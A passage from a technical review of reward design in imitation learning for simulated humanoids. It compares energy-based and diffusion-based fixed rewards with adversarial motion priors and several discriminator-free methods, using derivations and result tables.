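1. Choose 50 noise levels $\sigma$, falling from 20 to 0.01, with each level about 14% lower than the last.
2. Take an expert transition $x$, pick a level at random, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to get $x'$.
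3. Train a network $e(x',\sigma)$, called the energy, so that its slope at $x'$ points back towards $x$.
4. Freeze the network and train a policy with PPO, using the energy of each transition as its reward. Start at the highest noise level.
5. When the average energy has risen by a set percentage since the last switch, move to the next lower noise level. If it has fallen by that percentage, move back up.

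With the sign chosen so that high energy means close to the expert, the third step minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\nabla_{x'} e(x',\sigma) - \frac{x-x'}{\sigma^2}\Big\|^2.$$

Many expert transitions could have produced the same noisy $x'$, so the network's best output is an average over them. That average is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, so the ideal energy equals this log density plus a constant.

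The noise matters because a new policy's movements are nothing like the expert's. With a lot of noise, the density increases towards the expert's data even from far away. With little noise, it follows the data closely but gives poor guidance at a distance. Switching from high to low noise is meant to give the policy broad guidance first and precise guidance later.

### What still changes in NEAR

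Although an appendix to the paper describes NEAR's reward as "fixed, stationary", the main text notes that switching levels makes the reward non-stationary. Each level's energy is fixed, but the policy's progress determines which level is in use.

Switching noise levels only rescales the energy. Diwan and colleagues define the energy as $e(x',\sigma) = e(x')/\sigma$, where $e(x')$ is a single network that does not take the noise level as input. Moving down one level therefore multiplies every energy by about 1.17. This makes the energy landscape steeper but adds no finer detail, because every level ranks all transitions in the same order.

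A second moving part is easier to miss. PPO receives

$$\tanh\Big(\frac{e-b}{10}\Big),$$

where the baseline $b$ comes from the policy's average energy per step over its last three iterations. A transition with an energy of 12 earns 0.76 when the baseline is 2, but nothing once the baseline has risen to 12. So the reward would drift even if the noise level never changed.

This change in the reward is milder than in adversarial training. In the worked case, the adversarial reward favoured A at one point and B at another. NEAR's reward can't reverse like that, because neither rescaling the energy nor subtracting a baseline changes the order of two transitions. These adjustments can still change which policy earns the most in total, since $\tanh$ flattens large differences. Diwan and colleagues found that the return often dropped after switches at the later levels.

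### NEAR against adversarial motion priors

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with adversarial motion priors (AMP) on six types of movement, with five seeds each and only the learned reward. The table gives the pose error, which is the difference in body positions, in metres, after aligning the learned and expert motions in time. It also gives the spectral arc length, which measures smoothness. A spectral arc length nearer zero means smoother motion, but the target is the expert's value.

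| Movement (clips) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Arc length, NEAR | Arc length, AMP | Arc length, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | −7.5 | −8.8 | −5.4 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | −7.2 | −9.7 | −3.8 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | −6.9 | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | −6.6 | −8.1 | −12.3 |
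| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | −4.7 | −13.8 | −4.7 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | −5.6 | −3.2 | −3.4 |

AMP's pose error was equal to or lower than NEAR's on five of the six movements, and it varied less between seeds on five. NEAR came closer to the expert's smoothness on four.

Smoothness alone is weak evidence of imitation, because a robot that hardly moves can be very smooth. On the mummy walk, NEAR matched the expert's arc length almost exactly. But its average speed was 0.33 ± 0.40 m/s, against the expert's 0.73 m/s, so some of the five policies probably barely walked. AMP's policies all walked, though jerkily and too fast, at 0.98 ± 0.04 m/s.

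The spread between seeds casts doubt on the claim that a stationary reward brings reliability. Switching between noise levels does not fully explain the spread, because it was still larger than AMP's on all three motions when Diwan and colleagues trained NEAR at a single noise level of about 9.2. The pose errors in those runs were 0.49 ± 0.22 for walking, 0.62 ± 0.18 for running and 1.38 ± 0.80 for the crane pose.

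Adding a task reward at the same fixed level cut the spreads to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07. Diwan and colleagues suggest that a fixed component makes the total reward less non-stationary. For walking and running, a simpler explanation is that the task reward is given for moving forwards, which rules out some of the poor solutions that the energy alone allows. The crane pose result is harder to explain because its task reward is a constant, which the moving baseline should cancel, leaving only an energy with half its usual weight.

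A fixed reward may still steady an individual run. Diwan and colleagues show an AMP walking policy that got worse at around 16 million samples and later recovered, the kind of problem they hoped to prevent. But their tables report only results at the end of training, averaged over the 20 highest-reward trajectories from each policy. Runs can also improve steadily and still end with different results. Training many policies on one frozen energy network, then repeating this with other networks, would help show whether the spread comes from learning the reward or from learning the policy.

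NEAR did better than AMP when the humanoid also had to reach a target. Its task return was 2.75 against AMP's 2.23 for walking, and 1.74 against −0.15 for running, though AMP scored slightly higher when the humanoid also had to punch the target. For walking, NEAR took about 10 minutes to train the energy and 15 to train the policy, compared with 18 for AMP's joint training. Because the energy is fixed and can be reused, NEAR takes less time in total when training four or more policies.

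### Frozen diffusion models and reference tracking

*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pursues reuse more directly. It trains a diffusion model on motion data, freezes it, and rewards motions on which the model's error in predicting added noise is low. The paper reports motion quality comparable to adversarial methods. It also turns one model trained on 100 styles of movement into 100 style-specific rewards without retraining the model. Training a new policy doesn't require the original recordings, whereas AMP needs them to train each new discriminator.

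Even this reward isn't completely fixed. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the model's average squared error at noise level $k$. The reward is

$$r = \exp\Big(-\frac{\kappa}{3}\sum_{k}\frac{\epsilon_k}{\mu_k}\Big),$$

summed over three noise levels, where $\kappa$ sets the scale and $\mu_k$ is a running average of the error. As the policy improves, $\mu_k$ falls. With $\kappa=1$, a motion whose errors are half the running average earns 0.61. Once the average policy is that good, the same motion earns 0.37.

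In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared SMP with AMP on five tasks, with three seeds each. The first two columns give the task return for the original methods. The last two give the return with the paper's adapter, which emphasises the reference motions most relevant to the situation, such as running when the target is far away.

| Task | AMP | SMP | AMP with adapter | SMP with adapter |
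|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a location | 408 ± 1 | 376 ± 31 | 467 ± 8 | 437 ± 5 |
| Steering | 299 ± 12 | 496 ± 10 | 480 ± 6 | 512 ± 8 |
| Follow a trajectory | 184 ± 1 | 252 ± 1 | 302 ± 6 | 268 ± 1 |
| Dodge a ball | 424 ± 2 | 447 ± 6 | 458 ± 12 | 471 ± 3 |
| Dribble a ball | 319 ± 10 | 458 ± 5 | 456 ± 5 | 466 ± 2 |

SMP had higher returns than AMP on four tasks, by a wide margin on steering and dribbling. Neither method's returns consistently varied less between seeds. The adapter closed most of AMP's gap on steering and dribbling, even though AMP's discriminator kept training. This suggests that much of AMP's disadvantage came from irrelevant reference motions rather than from the changing reward. The returns measure task success, not how natural the motion looks, so a method could also get higher returns because its reward constrains the motion less.

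A much older kind of fixed reward scores how closely each pose follows a reference clip, frame by frame. The documentation for *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for motion imitation, warns that AMP is more prone to local optima than tracking, especially on highly dynamic movements. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' results, in which their hand-designed reward beat every adversarial version on the backflip, cartwheel and spin kick, but not on dancing or running. Tracking is less flexible, however, because the policy has to follow a particular clip even when a task calls for something else.

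### Four methods without a separate discriminator

Another group of methods removes the discriminator but doesn't learn a reward in advance.

**SQIL** (soft Q imitation learning) gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every transition of the policy's own a reward of 0. It then runs ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning on equal numbers of both. The labels never change, but the same state-action pair can appear on both sides. If the policy's samples are recent, the average reward that the critic sees for a pair is

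$$\frac{1\cdot\rho_E + 0\cdot\rho_\pi}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi} = D^*.$$

This is exactly the output of an ideal discriminator. SQIL doesn't train a discriminator, but an action's average reward still changes as the policy changes. In the worked case, A's average reward is 0.58 when the policy chooses A half the time, and 0.44 when it chooses A 90% of the time. Żołna and colleagues' oracle used the same labels, and its policy learned nothing when there were distractors on the table.

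**IQ-Learn** goes back to the original inverse reinforcement learning problem, where each candidate reward required a complete round of reinforcement learning. It searches over the value function $Q$ instead of the reward. Given $Q$, the best policy with an entropy bonus chooses actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$, and the value of a state is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The reward that would produce this $Q$ is $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, averaged over next states. Substituting it into the original problem gives

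$$\max_Q\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The inner maximisation has gone, because its answer is simply $V(s_0)$. In principle there is a single function to train and no opponent. The reward implied by $Q$ still changes until $Q$ settles. With continuous actions, a second network usually has to approximate the policy, and it can lag behind $Q$ much as a policy lags behind a discriminator.

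**ValueDICE**, the method of *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, rewrites the reverse KL divergence so that estimating it takes no samples from the current policy. It trains a function $\nu$ on

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nu(s',a')]}\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

At the optimal $\nu$, the exponent equals $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$ up to a constant, and this log-ratio is the negative of the ideal AIRL reward. ValueDICE therefore merges the discriminator and the critic into one network. The data can stay fixed, but the implied reward still changes with the policy, and training is still a minimax problem.

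Chirra and colleagues describe published results for these last two as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better. However, they were introducing an adversarial method of their own, so a neutral review would be stronger evidence.

**Successor feature matching** has better results. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and train a network to predict their discounted sum over the rest of an episode. Let $\psi_E$ and $\psi_\pi$ be the average sums for the expert and the policy. The reward that best separates the two, among all weighted sums of the features with a limit on the size of the weights, is proportional to

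$$r(s) = \phi(s)\cdot(\psi_E-\psi_\pi).$$

The method therefore uses a formula instead of training a discriminator. The features come from a network that learns to predict the next state. The method does not need expert actions.

The reward still changes as the policy changes. For fixed features, it is minus the gradient of $\tfrac12\|\psi_E-\psi_\pi\|^2$, so it is one of the changing rewards that Zahavy and colleagues describe. In the worked case with one feature per action, a 50/50 policy gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of −0.2, up to a constant factor. At 90/10 the signs reverse, as they do with a discriminator. Jain and colleagues say that their method is no less stable than the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. That seems too strong, since that inner algorithm would normally have a fixed reward.

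Jain and colleagues tested successor feature matching on ten simulated control tasks with fixed-length episodes, using one demonstration and ten seeds. Its mean normalised return was 16% higher than that of its competitors, which included IQ-Learn and three adversarial methods. When they replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm, TD7, with its weaker predecessor TD3, successor feature matching did almost as well as before, but the adversarial methods got considerably worse despite gradient penalties and other stabilising measures. They wrote or adapted two of the three adversarial baselines themselves, so differences in tuning may have affected the comparison. Still, the result suggests that the instability comes partly from training a discriminator, and that a reward can change with the policy without causing instability.

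Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*. They pair the policy's recent motions with expert motions so that the total distance is as small as possible, then fit a reward that rises along the paths between them. There is no discriminator, but they refit the reward after every rollout because, they argue, it has to track the policy. When a humanoid started from a fixed standing pose, their method learned to walk at 0.34 m/s, though it fell in 129 of 1,024 test episodes. AMP stood still, so it never fell. This comparison used one motion and one training seed, so it can't show how often either outcome would occur.

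### The case for a reward that moves

A fixed reward based on how common a movement is in the expert's data does not fall when the policy overuses that movement. Suppose an expert stands still 60% of the time and walks 40%. Standing poses are nearly identical, so their density is very high, and a policy that maximises density will stand forever. With an adversarial reward, standing becomes less rewarding than walking once the policy stands more than 60% of the time. For a policy that always stands, the ideal AIRL reward for standing is $\log 0.6\approx-0.51$, and walking earns far more. NEAR's policies for the left punch are consistent with this problem, as they moved at 0.01 m/s, compared with 0.06 m/s for AMP and 0.16 m/s for the expert.

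An entropy bonus can restore the balance, as it did for the fixed rewards of $\log 0.7$ and $\log 0.3$ in the worked case, and so can a penalty for departing from a reference policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* describes a method called coherent soft imitation learning, which extracts a reward by comparing a cloned policy with a reference policy, then trains on it. With perfect cloning and a 50/50 reference, the rewards would be 0.34 for A and −0.51 for B, the same as AIRL's first rewards. A policy that maximises these frozen rewards alone always chooses A. Adding a KL penalty of weight one towards the reference makes it choose A and B exactly 70/30. However, both remedies add a term that changes with the policy, so the total reward again changes somewhat during training.

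Adversarially learned rewards also require less demonstration data, because a classifier only has to find where the expert and the policy differ, whereas NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution. Diwan and colleagues give this as the reason NEAR did poorly with a single clip while AMP was less affected. This advantage should matter less when demonstrations are plentiful, as in Mu and colleagues' large motion dataset.

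A policy can also exploit errors in a frozen reward. Any learned reward is too high for some behaviors, and a policy that trains on it for long enough may find them. A frozen reward keeps overrating those behaviors, as Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator did with very long answers. A discriminator that keeps training would learn to classify those answers as the student's and score them lower.

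One fixed reward can serve many policies, and returns from different points in training are directly comparable if nothing rescales them. A method can also start with a fixed reward and change it later, as *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* does with a reward taken from a cloned policy.
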